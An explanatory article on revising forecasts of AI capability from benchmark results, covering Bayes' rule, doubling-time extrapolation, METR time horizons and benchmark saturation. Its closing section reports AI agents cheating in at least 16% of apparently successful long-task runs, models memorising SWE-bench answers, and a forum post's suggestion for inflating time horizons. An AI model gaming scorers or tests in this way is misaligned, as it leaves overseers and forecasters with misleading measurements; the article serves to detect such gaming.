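# Revising forecasts of AI capability on benchmark evidence, and judging extrapolations of exponential growth

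## What does a benchmark say about future AI?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be chemistry questions, faulty programs to repair or research problems in mathematics. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and outside groups run tests of their own. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model it released in September 2026, lists results on about forty tests.

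Forecasters plot the scores of successive models on the same test over time, draw a line through them, and extend it into the future. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the best known of these extrapolations helped set off calls for a slowdown in AI development.

### Three things people forecast

The narrowest kind of forecast predicts the score on a named benchmark at a given date. In Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, traders on a play-money prediction site bet on the best result by any AI system on a set of very hard mathematics problems by the end of 2026. At one point they put a 30% chance on a score between 60% and 70%, 27% on 70% to 80%, 12% on 80% to 90%, 4% on 90% or more, and the rest on lower scores. A forecast like this, which gives a probability to every possible outcome, is called a forecast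 distribution. Anyone can later check a forecast of a named score, although the market's creator still had to write rules for which systems count and what happens if the benchmark's makers revise the problems.

A forecast can also be about general capability. The research group Epoch AI estimates this with a capability index, which gives each AI system a single number derived statistically from its scores on many benchmarks. In September 2026, Lee put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 (*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Astra reached 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone, but on software engineering it scored 164, below Fable 5.1's 167. The general figure is therefore a kind of average over uneven abilities, and its points don't correspond to any everyday unit.

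The forecasts that matter most to policy concern milestones such as the automation of AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Small changes in a milestone's wording can move the forecast date by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to deploy the machines.

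A benchmark result bears on a milestone only by way of scores and general capability. A new score changes what a forecaster expects on that test and on similar ones; those expectations feed an estimate of general capability; and a belief about how much capability the milestone requires turns the estimate into a date. If the score *s* has nothing to add about the milestone *M* once the level of capability *c* is known, the chain has a simple form:

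P(M | s) = Σ P(M | c) × P(c | s), summed over all levels c.

In an invented case with two levels of capability, high and moderate, a result doubles the probability that capability is high, from 30% to 60%. A forecaster who gives the milestone a 50% chance by some date if capability is high and 10% if it is moderate will move from 22% to 34%. Another, who thinks the milestone depends mostly on other things and gives it 25% and 15%, will move from 18% to 21%. Both read the result correctly. Much of the disagreement over what a new score means for the automation of research is about P(M | c), the probability of the milestone given a level of capability, which the score does not change.

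### Why a percentage cannot keep doubling

The mathematics problems in the Manifold market come from FrontierMath, a benchmark of original problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. Tier 4 is its hardest part. Epoch estimates that the hardest problems take a specialist several days. A system earns one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise.

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5% when it launched on 11 July 2025, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). A few days later, Wolf (2025) reported in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* that OpenAI's o4-mini had scored 6.3%, or three of the 48 problems that Epoch AI kept private. GPT-5 Pro then solved six, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%, according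 to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. On a revised version of the tier, OpenAI lists scores of 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

From o4-mini's 6.3% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 83.0%, each of these scores is roughly two or three times the one before. This looks like exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. But a percentage score cannot exceed 100%, so one that starts at 5% can double only four times, to 80%. No successor to GPT-5.6 Sol could multiply its score by more than about 1.2.

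The first and last figures come from slightly different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* documents a June 2026 revision that corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7. A model can lose a point for a right answer to a faulty problem, so the revision may explain some of the jump from 38% to 83%. It cannot explain most of the rise since the launch, because a model that lost a point on every faulty problem could still have solved most of the others.

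Epoch declared the tier saturated in September 2026. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. This tier took fourteen months to saturate, although Epoch had once written on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks usually saturate in under two years.

The flattening near the top is a property of the test, not a sign that ability has stopped growing. Item-response theory is the statistical method behind both Epoch's index and the time horizons described below. In its simplest form, the logarithm of the odds of success on a task equals the system's ability minus the task's difficulty. Odds, unlike percentages, have no ceiling. A score of 5% corresponds to odds of 1 to 19, and 97.6% to odds of about 40 to 1, so while the score rose about twentyfold,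 the odds rose more than 700-fold. If ability grows at a steady pace, the score on tasks of similar difficulty follows a logistic curve, an S-shape that starts out like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling.

Harder tasks make the differences visible again. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, collected 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026, and gave five AI systems $300 of computing per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored zero. A forecaster with only these two benchmarks would have one series of scores that had ended, another that had barely begun, and no common unit to join them. This is the practical reason forecasters turned to scales without an upper limit.

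### Time horizon and the arithmetic of doubling

One such scale measures a task's difficulty by human time, which is how long a skilled person takes to do it. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced the scale in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An AI system's time horizon is the human time of the tasks that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. One of the paper's tasks is to write a short program that converts data files from one format to another, using rules worked out from examples, which takes a skilled person 56 minutes. A system with a 50% time horizon of 56 minutes would succeed at about half of its attempts on software tasks of that length.

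The time horizon does not measure how long the system works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The time horizon also does not imply an even chance of success on every task. GPT-5 has a time horizon of a little over two hours, and METR found that among tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

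Task length, measured in human time, has no upper limit, since some tasks take a person a month or a year. But each task has to be a single piece of work. Under METR's definition, a thousand one-hour problems in a row are still a one-hour task done a thousand times.

On this scale exponential growth is at least possible, and forecasters describe its speed by the doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. If the time horizon now is *h₀* and the doubling time is *d* months, then after *t* months it is

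h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d).

Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to early 2025. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) found 131 days, a little over four months, for the period since 2023. The table starts from 5 hours, close to METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, and applies both doubling times.

| Time elapsed | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
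|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| 1 year | 16 hours | 40 hours |
| 2 years | 54 hours | 320 hours |
| 3 years | 177 hours | 2,560 hours |

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of software, counts 40 hours as a working week, 167 as a working month and 2,000 as a working year. By that count, the slower trend reaches two working days after one year, and the faster one reaches a week. After three years, the slower trend has just passed a month, while the faster one is well past a year. An error in the doubling time can look harmless at first, but the resulting error in the forecast grows exponentially.

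On an ordinary graph both columns would be curves that hug the bottom and then shoot up. Forecasters therefore plot them on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples: the step from 5 hours to 10 is as high as the step from 160 to 320. Taking logarithms of the formula gives

log₂ h(t) = log₂ h₀ + t/d,

which is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/*d*. A doubling time of seven months means about 1.7 steps up per year, and one of four months means 3. A steady doubling time makes the line straight, and a shrinking one bends it upward. The straightness is purely an observation. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, release dates play no part in the calculation of time horizons, so nothing in the method forces the points onto a line.

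Although the scale has no upper limit, any actual set of tasks has a longest task. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and both one-year figures in the table are at or beyond that limit. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

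### Extending the past or reasoning from what tasks require

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) compares two ways to forecast AI capability. One is to extrapolate from past results. The other is to reason from first principles about the computing power, data and training signals a task requires, with the human brain as proof that some system can do it. Erdil argues that extrapolation is often the more reliable guide to the rate of progress on tasks that AI already does with some minimal competence, but that first-principles reasoning works much better for tasks that AI does very badly or cannot do at all.

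Erdil's evidence is a run of failed extrapolations. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne assumed that computers would continue to do only what a programmer could spell out in rules. Shortly afterwards, systems that learn from examples overturned that assumption. A 2016 *Harvard Business Review* table of what AI could do left out programming, mathematics and image generation. These cases support only part of the thesis, because both were wrong about which *kinds* of task AI would take on, and neither extended a measured series. Straight-line extrapolations from scores near zero do fail badly, though. If a score rose from 0 to 5% in a year, a straight line would predict another nineteen years to reach 100%.

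The alternative also has weaknesses, as Erdil's estimate shows. A brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second and learns from some 10²⁴ operations by the age of thirty. On most tasks, developers can already match both figures and the amount of data a person sees, but they still lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution needed at most 10⁴⁵ operations to find one, while AI developers had used perhaps 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ in total. Erdil spreads the probability of success evenly over the powers of ten in between. If the developers' total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers three of the fifteen powers of ten between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵, which gives a 20% chance. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for possible errors in the model, then argues that the true figure should be significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

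The even spread is an assumption, and a different one would give a different answer. The thousandfold growth also comes from a trend line, fitted to spending on computing instead of test scores. Ray Kurzweil's 1999 forecast, which Erdil cites as the best-known example of the method, likewise combined an estimate of the brain's computing power with Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips, to predict human-level AI in 2029. A forecaster can estimate from first principles what would be enough for a task, but still needs a trend to turn that estimate into a date.

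Anyone who reads about a new benchmark result has to decide how much to revise their forecast and how much to trust the trend line that the result falls on or departs from. These decisions depend on each other. If a result falls exactly on the trend line, a forecaster who already expected the trend to hold should barely revise their forecast, while one who expected it to have flattened by now should revise theirs a good deal.

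## How far should one result move a forecast?

How far a result should move a forecast depends on how much more probable the result was under one view of AI progress than under another. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, is easiest to apply in terms of odds:

odds of H after the result = odds of H before the result × P(result | H) / P(result | not H).

H is a hypothesis, such as that the time horizon doubles every four months. The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. A forecaster who gives H a 30% chance, or odds of 3 to 7, should move to 36% if the ratio is 1.3, 60% if it is 3.5 and 81% if it is 10. A ratio of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged. A high score is therefore weak evidence of a jump in ability if something else, such as practice on the test questions, would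 have produced it anyway.

The same rule applies to a whole forecast distribution. The forecaster multiplies the probability of each possible value by the probability of the result given that value, then rescales the products so they add up to 100%.

### When a record is bad news

None of these formulas contains the previous record. How surprising a result is depends on what the forecaster expected, so a record score that is lower than expected can be a reason to lengthen a forecast (move the expected date of a milestone later).

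In August 2025, METR measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes, up from the previous record of 1 hour 50 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had earlier seen fairly strong arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a time horizon of 8 hours by then. If the time horizon had instead doubled every seven months from the 1 hour 32 minutes of OpenAI's o3 in April, it would have reached about 2 hours 13 minutes. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5 ran from 1 hour 8 minutes to 4 hours 41 minutes. If measurement errors are of that size, the result was about 400 times as probable on the seven-month trend as on the 8-hour path. The exact figure is unreliable because it depends on the far tail of the error distribution, but the ratio is large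 on any reasonable assumption.

The same record could also justify an earlier forecast. ryan_greenblatt estimated that the doubling time was around 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer run. People who had expected the long-run pace to continue therefore had a reason to move their dates earlier, even though those who had put a lot of weight on 8 hours had a reason to move theirs later.

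A commenter in tdo's thread made a similar comparison for SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. The best score had risen from about 64% to 75% in the few months since the publication of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The scenario required 85% by the end of the month, so the rise counted against it.

### Conservation of expected evidence

If a success would raise the probability of a hypothesis, a failure must lower it. This follows from the way probabilities add up. For any possible result E,

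P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E).

The probability before the result is the average of the probabilities that would follow each of its two possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each outcome is. A forecaster should therefore expect an average revision of zero. This is called conservation of expected evidence.

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 40% chance by 2030 and is 80% sure that the next large model will set a record on some benchmark. If a record would raise the forecast to 42%, the absence of one must lower it to 32%, because 0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 32% = 40%. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an article on LessWrong, states the general rule that a high probability of weak evidence in one direction must be balanced by a low probability of strong evidence in the other. New flagship models set records so routinely that another record should raise a forecast only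 slightly, but a flagship that set none should lower it significantly.

A common way to break the rule is to take a solved benchmark as proof of rapid progress and an unsolved one as a sign that the laboratories are holding back their best models. Anyone whose probability of rapid progress would rise after either outcome should have raised it before seeing the result. Likewise, a forecaster who has raised a probability after each of the last five releases, and expects to raise it again after the next, should raise it now.

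Strictly, the rule holds only for probabilities and averages. A median date can drift predictably even when the forecaster makes no mistake, so it is better to track the probability that a fixed event happens by a fixed date.

### Cotra's forecast and the Opus 4.6 result

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of around 15 hours and an 80th of around 40. The longest at the time was about 5 hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. On 20 February METR estimated about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released only 2.5 months after Opus 4.5. On 3 March it lowered the estimate to about 12 hours after correcting an error in its statistical model. In response, Cotra (2026) guessed on 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, that the longest time horizon would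 be above 100 hours at the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

At a constant growth rate, a rise from 5 hours to 24 over twelve months would pass through 7 hours at 2.5 months and 12 hours in the seventh month. Compared with that path, Opus 4.6 was about four months early. How strongly did this result favour a faster doubling time?

Starting from 5 hours, a doubling time of seven months predicts 5 × 2^(2.5/7) ≈ 6.4 hours for Opus 4.6, and a doubling time of four months predicts 5 × 2^(2.5/4) ≈ 7.7 hours. The measurement is higher than both predictions, so if either doubling time is right, there must be some measurement error. METR's 95% interval, 5.3 to 66 hours, indicates how much error is normal. Suppose the errors are lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the measurement is normally distributed around the logarithm of the true value. A 95% interval then spans 3.92 standard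 deviations, so one standard deviation is (ln 66 − ln 5.3) / 3.92 ≈ 0.64. If a prediction lies *z* standard deviations from the measurement on this log scale, the relative probability of the measurement is exp(−z²/2).

| Doubling time | Predicted time horizon | Distance from 12 hours (*z*) | Relative probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6.4 hours | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 4 months | 7.7 hours | 0.69 | 0.79 |
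| 3 months | 8.9 hours | 0.46 | 0.90 |

The likelihood ratio of a four-month doubling time to a seven-month one is 0.79/0.62, or about 1.3. A forecaster who thought the two equally likely should raise the probability of four months from 50% to 56%. Even for a three-month doubling time, the ratio to seven months is only about 1.45.

The calculation makes two simplifying assumptions. It assumes lognormal errors, which are symmetrical in logarithms, although METR's interval extends further above 12 hours than below it. It also assumes that multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that this fails for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes but is close to true for longer ones.

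The starting value of 5 hours is also uncertain. METR (2026) first gave Opus 4.5 an interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and stressed that "we mean those error bars". METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated it on more tasks and narrowed the interval to between 2 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours 9 minutes. If this error is independent of the error for Opus 4.6, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.2. The two errors are probably correlated, though, because both models attempted the same tasks, and a wrong human time for a task distorts both estimates in the same direction. With a correlation of 0.8, much of the noise would cancel and the ratio would rise to about 1.8, which is still modest.

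Other defensible analyses of the same data weaken the evidence further. METR (2026) found that leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, lowers Opus 4.6's time horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, which would give a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1. Nearly all the drop came from a handful of machine-learning optimisation tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop only illustrates how much a few tasks can matter. Failures on very easy tasks also distort the fitted curve. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, which can only improve the model's record, the time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because a steeper curve then fitted the data. At 9 hours the ratio is about 1.1.

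A result can also move the forecast by changing the estimate of where AI systems are now. Suppose a forecaster expected 7 hours for Opus 4.6 and was as unsure of this as METR was of its measurement. The expectation and the measurement then deserve equal weight, and their midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 9 hours. After ten more months of growth, that becomes about 25 hours with a seven-month doubling time or 52 hours with a four-month one. This is a good deal more than Cotra's January median but well short of 100 hours. Most of the increase comes from the higher starting point, not from the slight shift towards faster growth.

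### What else supported the larger revision

Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally, and gave other reasons for the revision. METR estimated that 19 of its tasks would take a person more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of these at least once, and four in all six attempts. These successes make the result easier to believe than an abstract estimate of 12 hours, but they aren't separate evidence, since METR calculated the 12 hours partly from those attempts. METR had measured human times for only five of the 19 tasks.

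AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler and ported a large game to a new platform, projects that would take people weeks or months. This is closer to independent evidence, because none of these projects is in METR's set of tasks. But they came with unusually exact specifications, so they don't show what AI systems can do on ordinary software work of the same length. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* similarly concluded that the time horizon on easy-to-check software tasks seemed to be around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. The author had expected it to be only about 4 times as long.

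Much of the revision corrected the January forecast. Cotra had used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours, and had raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up. METR's original paper had already reported a doubling time of 118 days since 2024, which would have given 43 hours. The pace of 2025 alone, a doubling about every 3.5 months, would have given 54 hours. Cotra had also left out more than a month of growth by counting from the start of January, although Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 on 24 November.

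METR's re-estimate, which appeared two weeks after the January forecast, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. At that rate, a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on 24 November 2025 would grow to about 120 hours by the end of 2026. A forecaster who trusted this trend could therefore have reached Cotra's revised guess before METR measured Opus 4.6. Whether the revision was too large depends mostly on which past period best predicts future growth, and a likelihood ratio of 1.3 is only weak evidence about that.

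Cotra's estimate for a more distant milestone barely changed. In January Cotra had given a 10% chance that AI research and development would be fully automated by the end of the year. Cotra then heard that this seemed high, but in March thought 10% was about right. The time horizon in the forecast had more than quadrupled, but Cotra still saw research judgment and creativity as obstacles, which METR's software tasks do not test much.

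### Combining several results

Independent results that each barely move a forecast can together move it a lot if they support the same conclusion, because their likelihood ratios multiply. Three results with a ratio of 1.3 each have a combined ratio of 2.2, and nine have a combined ratio of more than 10, which moves a forecast from 50% to 91%.

Waiting for later results is often more useful than collecting more results now. If Opus 4.6 had measured 7.7 hours, as a four-month doubling time implies, the likelihood ratio favoring four months over seven would have been only 1.04, because the two predictions were too close for a noisy measurement to separate them. After one year, the seven-month and four-month predictions are 16 and 40 hours, and a measurement of 40 would give a ratio of about 2.6. After two years, they are 54 and 320 hours, and a measurement of 320 would give a ratio above 40.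 These ratios assume that the noise stays the same size, which requires METR to keep adding longer tasks.

Multiplication is only valid if the results are independent, given the hypothesis, and benchmark results rarely are. The forty or so results in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, for instance, all describe one model. If its developers found a better way to train models on tasks with checkable answers, scores in mathematics, programming and science could all rise for that one reason. A forecaster who treated ten such scores as independent evidence, each with a ratio of 1.3, would arrive at a combined ratio of almost 14. For *n* equally noisy results whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the number of independent results they are worth is

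n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Ten results with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two independent ones, and their combined ratio is about 1.6.

Agreement between forecasters can mislead in the same way. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved one member's median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of the same METR data, so its revision does not independently confirm Cotra's.

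A test is more informative when the cause of gains on other tests is unlikely to affect it. In its November 2026 update, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities continued to grow exponentially, while models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards success, has driven much of the progress in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to apply to tasks that require judgment. Forecasters would have learned little from another programming record, but the failures on judgment tasks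 bear directly on how soon AI could take over research.

### Results that nobody published

METR warns readers not to treat its time horizons as a complete record of the most capable models. It has limited capacity, and it publishes an estimate once the model is public and METR is confident in the figure. At one point its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without an estimate. A missing result is evidence only if its absence is more probable under one hypothesis than under another. The likelihood ratio is close to 1 if a laboratory is short of staff, but a missing result is weak evidence of a poor one if the organisation tends to withhold disappointing results.

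Selection can also make a published success nearly uninformative, even if the score is accurate. Suppose a test score has a 90% chance of rising if a new model is a real general advance, and a 50% chance if it isn't. A rise on a test that the forecaster chose in advance has a likelihood ratio of 1.8. Now suppose the developer runs five such tests, all independent, and publishes one score that rose. The chance that at least one of the five rises is nearly 100% if the advance is real and 97% if it isn't, so the ratio drops to 1.03.

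### Testing a series of revisions

It is hard to judge a single revision without knowing everything the forecaster knew. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, devised a test that uses only the forecaster's successive probabilities. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in probability. Uncertainty at probability p is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. If a forecaster follows Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, so people who change their minds a lot should, on average, end up correspondingly more certain.

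The proof takes one line. If a probability moves from *p* to *q*, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

Conservation of expected evidence requires the average value of *q* to be *p*, so the right-hand side averages zero.

In their 2019 draft, Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses. The chance of two heads starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first toss is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 100% or 0%, and the total movement is 5/16 either way. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to 0% and stays there, and the total movement is 1/16. The average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

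Suppose a forecaster's probability for an AI milestone by 2030 goes from 20% to 35%, 25%, 45% and finally 40%. The squared changes are 0.0225, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.0025, for a total movement of 0.075. Uncertainty increased from 0.16 to 0.24. Movement therefore exceeds the reduction in uncertainty by 0.155, the pattern overreaction to news would produce.

But one such series proves very little, because the equality holds only on average and a rational forecaster may have met a run of mixed news. Under Augenblick and Rabin's method, a single series that starts at 50% must have a total movement above 2.69 to reject rational updating with 95% confidence, and the total here is only 0.075. A single series with very little movement can never justify rejection. For a test that averages over many series, they recommend a total movement of at least 3, which would take about forty series like this one.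 The test also doesn't work on a list of median dates, because dates have no fixed scale for judging whether a change is large or small.

The test finds a bias when applied to large collections of forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin examined the probabilities that more than three thousand forecasters gave to nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justified. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Most new benchmark results are weak evidence, so forecasters who follow every release are likely to revise too much after each one. After a result like GPT-5's, which was strong evidence against an 8-hour time horizon, they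 are more likely to revise too little.

### Deciding in advance what would be bad news

A forecaster can guard against both errors by writing down, before a result arrives, what each hypothesis predicts and at what value the evidence would switch from favoring one to favoring the other. For Opus 4.6, that value was about 7 hours, midway between the predictions of 6.4 and 7.7 hours on a logarithmic scale. A measurement of 6.5 hours would have been a record, 30% above the previous best, but also weak evidence against four-month doubling. A forecaster who interpreted it only after the fact could easily have presented it as a sign of acceleration.

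The exercise also shows when a test has stopped being informative. METR's measurements are reliable only up to 16 hours, so the tasks on which it tested Opus 4.6 cannot distinguish a year-end time horizon of 24 hours from one of 100 hours. If no plausible benchmark score would be evidence against a forecast, then by conservation of expected evidence no score can be evidence for it.

| Observation | How the forecast should move |
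|---|---|
| Record score, above what the forecaster expected | Earlier; only slightly if the measurement is noisy |
| Record score, below what the forecaster expected | Later |
| Score close to the forecaster's median | Hardly at all |
| No record, when nearly every new model sets one | Later, by more than a record would have moved it earlier |
| Ten related scores rise with one new model | Earlier, by about as much as for one or two results |
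| A developer publishes the best of several tests | Hardly at all |
| No result, because the testers lacked time | No change |
| Records in programming, but failures on tasks of judgment | Later for milestones that require judgment, if the forecaster had expected success |

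## How can a gamed score be told from a real one?

A gamed score is partly due to something other than the ability the benchmark was meant to measure. The model may have seen the questions in training, or it may have exploited a flaw in the scoring program. Its developer may have trained it on the test's format or published only the best of many attempts. Forecasters can allow for these causes, even though they can rarely rule them all out.

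### What a chance of gaming does to the evidence

Suppose a model that is a real advance has an 80% chance of passing a certain score, and a model that isn't has a 10% chance. Passing then has a likelihood ratio of 8. Now add a probability *g* that gaming carries the model past the score whatever its ability. The ratio becomes

[g + (1 − g) × 0.8] / [g + (1 − g) × 0.1].

| Chance of gaming | Likelihood ratio of a pass | A 50% belief rises to |
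|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 89% |
| 10% | 4.3 | 81% |
| 20% | 3 | 75% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 62% |

Even a small chance of gaming makes a pass much weaker evidence, though its ratio reaches 1 only when gaming is certain. A fail remains equally strong evidence, because its ratio is (1 − g) × 0.2 divided by (1 − g) × 0.9, which is 0.22 for any *g* below 1. On a test that is easy to game, a forecaster therefore learns more from a disappointing score than from a high one.

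This assumes that gaming is equally likely whether or not the advance is real. If half of the models that were no advance had gamed scores, and none of the real advances did, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.5. A check for gaming can restore much of the score's lost value as evidence. With a 20% chance of gaming, a check that catches three-quarters of gamed scores and flags no genuine ones raises the ratio from 3 to 5.3 for a high score that passes.

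### Questions in the training data

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bugs from open-source Python programs. The model reads a description of each bug and tries to fix the code, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers screen a larger set. It stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 because, according to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), models had seen some of the answers and many of the tests were faulty.

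The original repairs are public, so they can easily end up in training data. To test whether models had memorized them, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns. GPT-5 had the answer and varied its prompts to draw out details, while another model judged how much the replies revealed. For some problems, all three models reproduced the original repair or the exact wording of the task. This proves that those problems were in their training data, but it doesn't show how many points that added to their scores.

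OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Some tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for features it didn't ask for. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the others would score about 84%.

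GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called edit_only, which the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the approximate version of the software that had introduced it. Solving such a problem is better evidence of memory than of skill. The 31 problems account for about 6 percentage points of the score, as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). Earlier models may have solved some of them too, so memory may not explain the whole gain.

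The flaws also affect how to interpret a missed forecast. In a survey that Epoch AI analysed, the median forecast for the best SWE-bench Verified score at the end of 2025 was 88%, but the actual score was 80.9%. Epoch doubted that faulty questions caused the shortfall, because earlier analyses had put the error rate at 5% to 10%, but OpenAI's later audit found a rate of at least 16%. A forecaster who took the shortfall as a sign of slowing progress would have been misled by faults in the test.

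OpenAI now recommends a successor, SWE-bench Pro. The same questioning found fewer and milder cases of memorization there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

### Practice for the format, and the best of many attempts

Asking a model about a benchmark's answers does not reveal whether its developer trained it on similar tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, points out that most of the tasks behind METR's time horizons come from a collection with published descriptions. Only 14 tasks fell in the range of a few hours where the best models were then improving, and the post suggests that training on cybersecurity contests would lengthen a model's time horizon. The post does not show that any developer has done this. Such training would also produce real skill at cybersecurity contests, but it would be a mistake to read that skill as progress in software work generally.

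Publishing only the highest score from several variants of a model inflates the result, even without special training. At a true success rate of 80%, chance alone gives the score on 500 independent questions a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. If a developer tests ten equally good variants, the highest score will be 2.8 points too high on average. The excess is smaller if the variants tend to fail on the same questions.

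Choosing among attempts at a single problem can have a much larger effect. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds. But somebody has to recognise the correct attempt, and if a person does this, the score partly reflects that person's judgment. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on the first batch of First Proof, a set of ten research problems in mathematics. For some of the answers in OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), people chose the best of a few attempts. Those answers show what the model could produce with expert help in choosing, rather than its success rate alone.

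### Tricking the scorer

When METR measures a time horizon, it runs a model six times on each task, for a total of about a thousand runs. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several human reviewers then read the flagged runs and correct the scores. METR estimates that the whole process takes at least one to two weeks. For its January 2026 update, METR also removed 15 tasks and changed 53, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring was wrong or the task was easy to exploit.

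According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the AI agent had cheated in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours. At that rate, if an agent appeared to succeed in 50 of 100 such runs, no more than 42 of those successes would be real. The 16% is a minimum because it counts only the cheating that METR detected.

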